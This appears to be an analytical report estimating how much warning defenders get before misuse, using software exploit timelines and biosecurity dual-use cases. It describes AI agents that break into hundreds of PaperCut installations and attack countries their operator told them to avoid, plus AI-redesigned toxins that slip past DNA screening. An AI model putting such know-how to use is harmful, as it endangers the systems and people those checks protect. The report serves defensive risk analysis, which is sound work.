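Ablon's 2017 study of privately held exploits, for the research organisation RAND, found that zero-day flaws and their exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years between discovery and public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. After one year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile. At a constant rate, that is a little over 1% in 90 days, the time researchers commonly give a manufacturer to fix a flaw before they disclose it. On these figures, a defender who finds a flaw first and keeps it private is fairly safe for three months.

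The true risk of rediscovery is higher than 5.7% a year, because RAND could count only disclosed rediscoveries, not those by attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet. The exploits also came from skilled specialists who looked for flaws that others would miss. Neither condition holds for AI capabilities, where several companies train similar models in similar ways and tend to reach the same abilities within months of each other.

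RAND also measured the time from finding a flaw to building a working exploit, and the median was 22 days. This is the closest older counterpart to Microsoft's figure of under 24 hours, although the two measurements start at slightly different points. So for most of the period RAND studied, even an expert attacker who learned of a flaw on the day it was published would typically have needed about three weeks to exploit it. AI models that write exploits have since shortened that time.

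Attackers who find a flaw first can exploit it for months or even years before it is disclosed. In the 18 cases that Bilge and Dumitraş found in 2012, attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of about eight months. Nobody had previously known that 11 of the 18 flaws were exploited before disclosure. Mandiant's figure of −7 days therefore does not mean that attackers typically have a week's head start.

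Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's much larger collection gives a median head start of only about four days. The estimates probably differ because Bilge and Dumitraş looked back for the earliest traces of each exploit, while most modern catalogues record when somebody first noticed an attack. If so, four days is closer to the time between noticing an attack and telling the public about it. The 2012 sample is small and old, but its method was better suited to finding when an attack began.

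The third study, by Householder and colleagues, dated the release of public exploit code, not the first attacks, so its two-day median is not a time-to-exploit. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of exploit code and the start of attacks, so the release date is a poor substitute for the date of the first attack. About 4% of flaws had public exploit code within a year, a higher share than were known to be exploited in any of VulnCheck's half-years. The periods and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that attackers leave many ready-made exploits unused. The same may be true of people with access to a dangerous AI model.

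### WannaCry as a worked example

WannaCry was malicious software that spread by itself through a flaw in Windows, locked the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. The full sequence of events leading to the outbreak took longer than the 59 days that accounts of time-to-exploit often give as its lead time, because those accounts start counting at the patch.

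| Date | Event | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 or earlier | The US National Security Agency (NSA) finds the flaw and builds an exploit, EternalBlue | About −5 years |
| 31 March 2016 | A hacking group called Buckeye attacks through a related flaw | −348 |
| Early 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft | A few weeks before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for both flaws | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
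| 2 May 2017 at the latest | Criminals use EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers | 49 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry breaks out | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, a more destructive program, spreads partly with the same exploit | 105 |

The lead time depends on who counts as a defender. The NSA, which has a defensive role as well as an offensive one, had more than five years between discovering the flaw and WannaCry. Microsoft had perhaps three months. Its customers, who learned of the flaw from the patch, had 59 days, or 49 if the quieter cryptocurrency scheme counts as the first misuse. It should, because the criminals broke into other people's machines.

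The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group called Buckeye had been using a version of an NSA tool, together with an exploit for another flaw fixed by the same patch, as early as 348 days before the patch came out. If the dangerous capability is defined as breaking into Windows computers through this part of the system, this was its first known misuse by outsiders, and any defender who started on 14 March was too late to stop it. Installing the patch within seven weeks blocked EternalBlue before the later attacks in the table, although NotPetya also used stolen login details and so reached some patched computers.

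The release of a finished exploit seems to have mattered more than the release of the patch. Skilled attackers could have studied the patch from 14 March, but the first known criminal campaign came only after the Shadow Brokers leaked a working exploit. That campaign began at most 18 days after the leak, and WannaCry followed at 28 days. For an AI capability, the nearest equivalent of the leak is the day when unskilled people can use a model that does the skilled work for them. The 31 days between the patch and the leak depended on exploit-writing being slow and difficult, and defenders can no longer count on that.

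WannaCry is famous for the damage it did, so it is not a typical case. Its 59-day gap between patch and attack is close to Mandiant's average for the following two years, but more than half of the N-days in the 2023 sample were exploited in less than a month.

### The range for typical and for attractive flaws

In the software record, the time available to respond depends on how attractive the flaw is to attackers and on who finds it first. The last column below shows when attackers had exploited a tenth of the flaws. A response can take no longer than this if it must come before exploitation in 90% of cases.

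| Kind of flaw | Median time to exploitation | A tenth exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Any published flaw | No exploitation seen | Not reached |
| Exploited flaw of any age and importance, 2026 | 80 days after publication | By the day of publication |
| The same, leaving out flaws public for over a year | Less than a month after publication | By the day of publication |
| Attractive flaw that defenders patched first, 2023 | Between a week and a month after the patch | Within a day of the patch |
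| All attractive flaws, 2023 | Before the patch | Before the patch |

For a typical exploited flaw, the range is thus a few weeks to about three months after publication. For the most attractive targets, it runs from well before the patch to about a month after. A week now seems a more realistic upper end than a month, given CISA's recent median of five days and the four days in the BeyondTrust case.

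If a defender finds the flaw first, the lead time also includes the period when the flaw is secret. With 90 days of secrecy followed by a week before the first attack, the lead time would be a little over three months. This favourable case assumes that no attacker already knew about the flaw and that nobody leaked it. If the flaw leaked on the first day, the lead time would be only a week.

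## Adjusting the software estimate for AI-written exploits

Most of the attacks behind these estimates happened before AI models could write exploits well. To use a published flaw, an attacker has to work out what the patch fixes, write an exploit, find machines without the patch and get into them unnoticed. AI models can now write some exploits in hours, where specialists used to need weeks. It is less clear whether first attacks also come sooner, because attackers ignore many flaws for reasons other than the difficulty of writing an exploit.

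### Anthropic's experiment with published patches

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how quickly Claude models could turn patches into exploits. They used 18 Firefox patches and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They switched off the safeguards on the publicly available models.

The Firefox flaws were all in the component that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Each model worked in a container without internet access. The researchers gave it the source code fix by Mozilla, Firefox's developer, along with the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. They withheld the bug report, the security advisory and Mozilla's test for the fix. The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, to prove it had found the right flaw. It then had to read a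 random secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach, again only on the old version.

Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The researchers gave the models the compiled program from before and after the patch, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the differences between the two versions, and Microsoft's short public advisory. The models started with an ordinary user's rights on a test machine and had to gain full control of it. To grade an attempt, the researchers rebuilt the exploit and ran it on a fresh machine, and a language model checked for cheating. All 21 flaws were newer than the models' training data.

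| Model | Firefox flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (restricted) | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 (public) | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and its eighth after about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. The human specialists in RAND's study needed a median of 22 days per exploit. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

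Few defenders install patches that quickly. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before they reach users, a median of 19 days before for these patches. Anyone reading the code could have had an exploit more than two weeks before most of the fixes shipped. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

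These times are best cases, though, because the researchers counted the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. The attempts must have run in parallel, since the model triggered 13 Firefox flaws within 40 minutes but took at least about 12 minutes on each. An attacker who tried once would often wait longer or fail. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, it triggered seven of the 18 on every attempt. It produced no exploit for more than half of the patches, although an attacker could spend more on each patch than the researchers allowed.

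The test conditions were also easier than a real attack. The researchers ran Firefox's JavaScript component as a separate program, and an attack on the whole browser usually takes further steps. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine. Xiao and colleagues note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources. The experiment measures the time to write an exploit, which is only part of the time to a first attack.

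Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". Defenders who use such ratings to decide which patches can wait are relying on a judgement about human attackers, which may not predict the flaws that attackers using AI will choose.

### What attackers have done with AI

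The exploit that Google reported in May 2026 targeted a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. It bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication but required a valid login, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained an invented severity score, detailed help menus and textbook-style explanatory comments.

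Those features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google's other argument is that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models spot more easily than older scanning tools do. The attackers' errors would probably have hampered the mass attack they planned, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company's discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The case makes it very likely that criminals have used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, but it does not show how long the work took.

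A campaign against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing, gives a better idea of the speed. *Agents Gone Wild*, by GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, describes how, on 31 August 2026, an attacker who probably spoke Russian used AI to develop, test and deploy exploits for two PaperCut flaws. The attacker first practised on a private copy of the software, then directed hundreds of AI agents at real targets. The agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

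*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes GreyNoise's finding that the agents ran on a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex, which served only as the software that let the model use tools. The attacker therefore did not need Mythos Preview or any other restricted model. *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (The Hacker News, 2026) is less clear because it names both Codex and a DeepSeek model, which makes it sound as if both companies' models did the work.

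The attacker took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to running code on a victim's machine, but that is not the lead time, because this attacker was not the first. The maker of PaperCut had already confirmed attacks in late August and released emergency patches, so somebody was exploiting the flaws before most customers knew of them. Customers had a few days to install the patch before the campaign of 31 August, which was enough for those who did so at once but not for those who took a week.

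AI seems to have made the biggest difference after the first intrusion. Once the automated campaign began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Older attacks often stayed small for weeks or months before spreading widely, which gave many potential victims time to install a patch after the first reports. Defenders can no longer count on that delay. However, the intrusions were mostly shallow. The agents collected login details from 280 victims but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. They also attacked victims in Russia, China and other countries that their operator had told them to avoid.

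### The PHP flaws and the value of a rumour

The two PHP flaws of October 2026, which the press called PHP2Shell, are the best-dated case of an attack before disclosure. But the first confirmed success came 11 days after the first attempt.

| Date | Event | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | PHP's maintainers reserve CVE numbers for the flaws | −9 |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted exploit | −4 |
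| 21 October | PHP releases the patches | 0 |
| 26 October | CISA lists both flaws as exploited | 5 |
| 28 October | An exploit succeeds on one of GreyNoise's decoy machines | 7 |

In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the start of exploitation to the 17 October attempt and reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026), Amazon could not tell whether that first attempt would have worked on a real system. Two days after the patch, dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that no attempt had yet succeeded and that most available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack and then withdrawn the report.

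*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) records 209,276 attempts on GreyNoise's decoys by 28 October and two successes, both from the same address. The first success may have come earlier, because Corvin (2026) reported the same day, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. The maintainers knew of the flaws by 12 October. Their lead time was therefore at least five days if a possibly useless attempt counts as misuse, and about two weeks if only a success does. The second figure fits the definition of misuse better, since an attacker whose exploit doesn't work doesn't yet have the capability. A cautious planner would still use five days, because the failed attempt shows that others may already have known of the flaws.

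The early attempt does not show that AI was involved. Somebody outside the project seems to have known or guessed about the flaw, but they could have learned of it from a leak.

But AI has made small leaks more dangerous. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, discovered in August 2026 that his AI agents could find a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could have been exploiting it well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison concludes that open-source projects need new ways of handling flaws they have not yet fixed, because the usual embargoes rely on vague hints being harmless.

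This is one expert's experience with software he knows well, so we can't infer from it how often a stranger with a rumour would succeed. But if strangers can do it at all, the favourable case of 90 days' secrecy becomes much less likely. The maintainers would have to hide the flaw's existence and rough location as well as its details. An unusual burst of work on one part of a program could be enough of a hint.

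### What the exploitation counts show

Mandiant's average time-to-exploit was already negative for 2024. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, describes AI exploit writing as "nascent" at the start of 2026, when models rarely succeeded against real targets. AI-written exploits therefore cannot explain why the average went negative, and the 2025 figure of −7 days is not a measure of AI's effect.

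The best argument that little has changed comes from Garrity, who found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI. That is 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all flaws in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's own figures appear to show even less exploitation. Of the 23,019 findings the company had reported, 126 had become published CVE entries and one was known to be exploited. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI discovery has been "real but modest".

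The 1.4% includes attacks on years-old flaws, so the two percentages are not quite comparable. A fairer comparison for recent flaws is the roughly 0.5% that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. If most of the 1,061 flaws found with AI were also recent, attackers may have exploited them about twice as often as other flaws, or a little less once later attacks on the other flaws are counted. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of AI-found flaws that were exploited runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

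A higher rate would not be surprising. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026), Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google attributes this to researchers mostly pointing AI agents at important systems. If so, the difference comes from where defenders look. Google also warns that public records undercount AI discoveries, partly because cloud companies often fix such flaws without publishing them.

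More importantly, all these figures concern flaws that people found with AI and disclosed, so they are weak evidence of how quickly attackers work when they use AI themselves. Garrity's count of flaws exploited within 31 days is more relevant. It had not grown noticeably by the first half of 2026, though it should have risen if AI had greatly sped up attacks by then, especially with so many more flaws to choose from. But the count ends in June, when Anthropic still restricted the model that had done best at writing exploits, and some attacks from the first half of the year will come to light later.

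Google's data, which run to the end of August, show more change. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers used 22 zero-days in August alone, twice the monthly average for the year. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate quadrupled. Most of the growth in exploitation came from N-days, as expected if AI were turning patches into attacks, but Greig reports that Google's researchers call that explanation only "possible".

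A larger number of exploited N-days does not prove that attackers exploit each one sooner, because they may be exploiting more flaws at the same speed. Disclosures have also roughly doubled, and by Google's count the share of flaws that attackers exploit has barely changed, from 0.26% in 2025 (127 of about 48,000) to 0.23% in 2026. To show a change in speed, Google would have to publish the time from patch to first attack in both years, for flaws of similar importance tracked for the same length of time.

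The newest reports cover attacks that happened too late to be included in these counts. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. Any effect on exploitation times would appear in figures for late 2026 and 2027.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Chauvin argues that using AI to find flaws will eventually help defenders more than attackers, but that using AI to write exploits mostly helps attackers. Until now, both sides have searched only small parts of the software in use and seldom found the same flaws, so attackers could still use most of what they found. AI can search whole programs cheaply, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers have no zero-days left. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, has already found 70–80% of the severe flaws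 in the programs it has examined.

The arithmetic shows why the period before that could be worse. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find and fix a share d. Attackers are left with

N × a × (1 − d).

If there are 1,000 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 5%, attackers have about 48 usable flaws. If better tools raise both shares to 50%, attackers have 250, and at 75% they still have 188. The number returns to about 48 only when both sides find 95%. If defenders get the tools first and find 75% while attackers still find 5%, only about 13 usable flaws remain.

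The formula assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. Chauvin expects them to overlap a good deal if both sides examine the same code with the same model, which helps defenders because they will have fixed more of what attackers find. But overlap also shortens lead time, because an attacker is more likely to find a flaw that a defender is still repairing in secret. If a widely available model can find the flaw, the chance of this happening within 90 days must now be higher than the roughly 1% that RAND's figures imply, though nobody has measured by how much.

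Chauvin expects a rough transition in 2026 and 2027 for a different reason. Every flaw that defenders find in software already in use leads to a patch, and the patch reveals the flaw to attackers. Users who are slow to install the patch, or whose devices never receive updates, become less safe than they were before defenders found the flaw. The main defensive use Chauvin sees for AI exploit writing is proving that a reported flaw is real, which saves maintainers a lot of checking and helps organisations decide what to patch first.

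Chauvin predicts that attackers will exploit every flaw they can. In 2025 CISA added about 240 flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws, while about 4,000 new flaws received the top severity rating, "critical". Chauvin attributes this 17-fold difference mainly to attackers' lack of time. That is probably too simple, since attackers left many ready-made exploits unused even before AI could write them, and some critical flaws are in software that few valuable targets run. Still, the number of exploited high-risk flaws rose in Google's data, as one would expect if Chauvin were right.

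### How far to shorten the estimate

There is good evidence that AI has cut the time between learning about a flaw and having a working exploit, from weeks to hours for many flaws. The PaperCut campaign suggests that mass attacks can now follow almost immediately. Nobody has yet shown that the first attack on a typical flaw comes sooner, or that attackers exploit a larger share of flaws.

For attractive flaws that defenders patch before attackers exploit them, the estimate can be roughly adjusted by subtracting the time that exploit writing used to take. In Mandiant's 2023 sample, the median time from patch to exploitation for such flaws was somewhat less than a month. Subtracting RAND's 22 days for writing an exploit leaves a few days. AI saves less time where attackers bought an exploit or copied a published one, and an attack that used to come after six months was probably delayed by something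 other than exploit writing. Still, a median of a few days agrees with the four days in the BeyondTrust case and the five-day median in CISA's catalogue.

The adjustment barely changes a 90% requirement for flaws that attackers are sure to exploit, because even a one-day response was already too slow in 2023.

For a flaw that attackers may ignore, the estimate still depends heavily on p, the chance that they ever exploit it. With the timing in VulnCheck's data, a one-month response met the 90% requirement if p was below about 26%. If AI moved all of those attacks into the first month, p would have to be below 10%. Based on Chauvin's figures, p was very roughly 6% for critical flaws in 2025, so a one-month response would meet the requirement even if all attacks came in the first month, but not if p also doubled. An evaluator should therefore watch the share of serious flaws that attackers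 exploit at least as closely as the time-to-exploit.

For the most attractive flaws, a planner should now assume that there is no safe period after publication, so all the useful lead time has to come before it, while the flaw is still secret. The PHP maintainers learned of their flaws at least nine days before releasing the patches, and the first attempt came at least four days before the release.

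## Estimating the gap from biosecurity findings

Attackers now exploit the most attractive software flaws within days of publication. In biology, the five best-known dual-use findings have gone between nine and 26 years without any publicly known misuse. But for most of that time only people with long laboratory training could have used the findings, and five cases are too few to rule out a lead time of a few years.

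### Five findings and what authorities did

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published an unexpected result with mousepox. It raised the fear that somebody could alter smallpox, a related virus, to defeat the vaccine. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the Australian government thought publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise accidentally make a more dangerous virus. A year later a team in New York State made working poliovirus in the laboratory. Shea (2006) reports in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* that the team's leader, Eckard Wimmer, presented the work as proof that terrorists could make such a weapon without access to a dangerous microbe.

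In 2005 US scientists rebuilt the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and in 2011 two teams modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. In 2017 news came out that a Canadian team had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, as a step towards a new vaccine. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accept that their work could help somebody make smallpox. Gregory Koblentz, one of the critics whom Imperiale (2018) introduced in *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, argued that the scientific and commercial case for the project was weak.

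| Finding | Experts saw the danger | Published | What authorities did | Publicly known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox result | Before publication | 2001 | The Australian government favoured publication | None |
| Poliovirus synthesis | By publication | July 2002 | The US government set up an advisory board on such research after a 2004 report | None |
| 1918 influenza reconstruction | Before publication | October 2005 | The new board reviewed the work and supported publication | None |
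| H5N1 transmissibility | By September 2011 | May and June 2012 | The board advised cuts, then reversed itself | None |
| Horsepox synthesis | By 2017 | January 2018 | US funding rules did not apply, because a company had paid | None |

The dates when experts recognised the danger are vague, so it is easier to measure the gap from publication. Over periods this long, the choice makes little difference.

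### How defenders spent their time on H5N1

H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, described its results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other team, in Wisconsin. Both teams sent their papers to leading journals, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice.

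In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Its members said in a comment reported by The Scientist that the potential harm exceeded the benefits. In January the researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. At the end of March the board reversed its decision. It voted unanimously for full publication of one revised paper and 12 to 6 for the other, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

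The experimental details had hardly changed, and the revisions mostly concerned the findings' importance for public health (Medical Xpress, 2012). The board said it had heard new evidence that sharing the data would help guard against a pandemic, and it saw no immediate terrorism threat. *Flu Review Criticized* (Richards) reports that one member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, criticised the second review in a letter to the National Institutes of Health. The government accepted the board's advice in April, and the papers appeared in May and June.

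Defenders therefore had eight months between the conference and the first publication, and they spent most of that time deciding whether to publish. Rules took longer, starting with a framework for funding H5N1 work that the US health department issued in February 2013. The government paused funding for a wider group of experiments in October 2014 after a series of laboratory accidents. A permanent framework followed in December 2017, more than six years after the conference. Epstein points out that even the 2024 version covered only government-funded research. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* cites the horsepox project as an example of research that such rules miss.

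More than fourteen years without known misuse do not prove that the board was right to change its mind. If the chance of misuse were 5% a year, which most people would find alarming, a period this long without misuse would still occur nearly half the time. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* reported that experts disagreed mainly about these probabilities, which no accepted method could establish. The years since then without known misuse have narrowed the range of plausible estimates only a little.

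### What zero misuse in 95 case-years can show

By December 2026 observers had watched the five findings for about 26, 24, 21, 14.5 and 9 years, or roughly 95 case-years in all. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of misuse at

3/95 ≈ 3.2% per finding per year.

At that rate, half of all such findings would be followed by misuse within

ln 2/0.032 ≈ 22 years.

The true median may be much longer, but the record does not rule out one as short as 22 years. At the upper bound, misuse would follow a tenth of the findings within about 3.3 years. A three-year response would therefore meet a 90% requirement if the calculation's assumptions hold.

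The calculation makes the generous assumptions that the five findings are independent, that every misuse is public knowledge, and that one constant rate applies to the whole period. The table shows how the bound changes when each assumption fails on its own.

| Assumption | Highest yearly rate | Median at that rate | A tenth misused within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent findings, constant rate, all misuse noticed | 3.2% | 22 years | 3.3 years |
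| Observers notice only half of all misuse | 6.3% | 11 years | 20 months |
| The five findings amount to a single case, watched since 2001 | 12% | 6 years | 11 months |
| Only 2025 and 2026 resemble the future | About 30% | 2.3 years | 4 months |

The five findings are not independent, because the same people could misuse several of them. The poliovirus and horsepox work both showed what laboratories could do with made-to-order DNA, and anyone able to misuse one result could probably have misused others. If no one like this emerged between 2001 and 2026, all five findings would have gone unused for the same reason. The record would then be closer to one 26-year test than to five separate tests.

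The rate is also unlikely to have been constant. Equipment has become cheaper, more people have learned the techniques, and AI models can now answer questions that used to require an experienced colleague. If these changes substantially raised the risk from the start of 2025, only the last two years reflect the current risk, and they contribute about 10 of the 95 case-years.

Without assuming a constant rate, we can use only five cases, each followed for almost nine years or longer. None of the five led to misuse, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 45% that such a finding leads to misuse within nine years (0.55^5 is about 0.05). Bringing that figure down to 10% would require 29 findings with no misuse.

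Shea lists four other papers from 2001 to 2003 on the genetics of dangerous microbes. Including them would double the case-years and reduce the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%. But these papers gave attackers less direct help, so including them could understate the risk from papers that gave more.

### State programmes and misuse that stays secret

A government that used a published finding in a weapons programme would try to keep the work secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but ran a large programme anyway, which Russia admitted only in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up. If a state had started work on one of the five findings soon after publication, the public might still not know.

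Nobody has shown publicly that a state programme used any of the five. There is better evidence that public statements have encouraged biological weapons programmes. Lewis and colleagues give two examples in which such statements revealed that others feared the weapons, but taught no technique. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that they thought the weapons useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological programme.

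An announcement that an AI model has crossed a dangerous threshold could have the same effect. It would prompt defenders to start work but also give attackers an idea, so lead time would be shorter than if the evaluator had told only the people who needed to know. Lewis and colleagues add that trying to suppress a finding after it has attracted attention can make matters worse by advertising it. That was a risk with the H5N1 findings, which became world news months before either paper appeared.

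Secrecy can slow the defence as well. In 2013 researchers reported what they thought was a new form of a deadly toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no treatment existed. Without the sequence, most of the laboratories that could have developed a treatment were unable to work on one. When others eventually obtained samples, they found that the toxin was less new than reported and that existing treatments worked against it. An evaluator who shares a worrying AI result with only a handful of people also risks leaving a false alarm uncorrected.

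### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order resembles something dangerous. In the autumn of 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that it kept its function but the software no longer recognised it. Two large manufacturers ran thousands of the redesigned versions through their checks, and nearly all passed, though nobody made the toxins.

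The project's page lists the first internal report, by Wittmann and Horvitz, under 27 October 2023. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that a White House biosecurity official brought the paper to the workshop and advised Horvitz not to distribute it. Microsoft then formed a small confidential team with the manufacturers and the makers of their screening software, modelled on the emergency teams that respond to software flaws. Under their rule, described in Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, anybody who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told.

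| Date | Event | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz find the flaw | 0 |
| Within a week or two | The main screening programs receive a first fix | 1–2 weeks |
| About July 2024 | Manufacturers around the world learn of the flaw and the broader fix | 9 months |
| December 2024 | The team publishes a first version of its paper | 14 months |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes the full paper | 24 months |

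Technical work took up little of the two years. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that the team wrote its paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish and how. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. The team eventually published the paper but placed the most sensitive data and code with the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which decides who may see them.

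The later tests used about 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one screening program initially flagged about 23% of them. After the fixes, the programs flagged 72% on average. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that only about 3% were missed. That figure must refer to the versions most likely to work as toxins, since Ticong also reports that the updated programs caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. The 3% is the better measure of the remaining danger, because missing a design that would not work does no harm.

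The response took a week or two for the toxin in the first test, and about nine months for a broader fix available to the whole industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Some manufacturers do not screen orders at all, so the response is still unfinished if the defence must cover every manufacturer. Nobody has reported misuse of the flaw, so the lead time is censored at more than three years. Both the first fix and the broader one came before publication and before any reported misuse.

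This is the best example in biology of an actionable warning, but defenders had unusual advantages. They found the flaw themselves, screening already existed, and the few companies that controlled the software could update it without asking their customers to do anything. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces private efforts to prevent misuse back to the poliovirus synthesis of 2002. The industry adopted common standards only in 2009, and US government guidance followed in 2010, according to *ADAPT*. Creating the defence therefore took seven or eight years, compared with between two weeks and nine months to improve it.

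The flaw may also have been less useful to attackers than the screening results suggested. A laboratory study with harmless proteins found that the available AI tools probably could not change a protein enough to get past the updated software while keeping the protein functional. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cite that study and add a harder test in which they disguised the orders further. Two of the four screening programs performed well without changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The difficulty of the attack may therefore explain the three years without misuse as much as the speed of the fix does.

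The protection will not last indefinitely. Wittmann and colleagues expect the current kind of screening to fail if design tools learn to make working proteins that look nothing like known ones. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, wants to repeat the exercise every six months, and noted in 2025 that the AI tools in the study were already two years old. In *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, Schneier (2025) expects AI to improve faster at designing dangerous things than at detecting their components. If he is right, the next generation of tools may reopen a weakness that has been fixed, so an evaluator cannot treat a fix as the end of the response.

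### When AI models began to supply the skill

Chatbots pose a different problem from design tools because they can explain laboratory work to people who have never done it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter biology safeguards as a precaution, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain a biological weapon.

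Anthropic asked people to draw up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some of them with help from one of its models. Those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, which was below the company's threshold of five times for unacceptable risk. That threshold is hard to interpret because the people without the model scored 25% on average, so a fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic was right not to rely on the result as proof of safety.

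OpenAI took a similar precaution that summer. In April, it had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When it released GPT-5 in August, it applied its safeguards for high biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies acted when they could no longer show that a model was safe, before they had proof that it was dangerous. This makes detection earlier and so lengthens the lead time, but it also makes false alarms more likely and leaves it uncertain when the dangerous capability emerged. Only about a year and a half has passed since Anthropic's decision, which is far too short to estimate how long misuse takes to follow.

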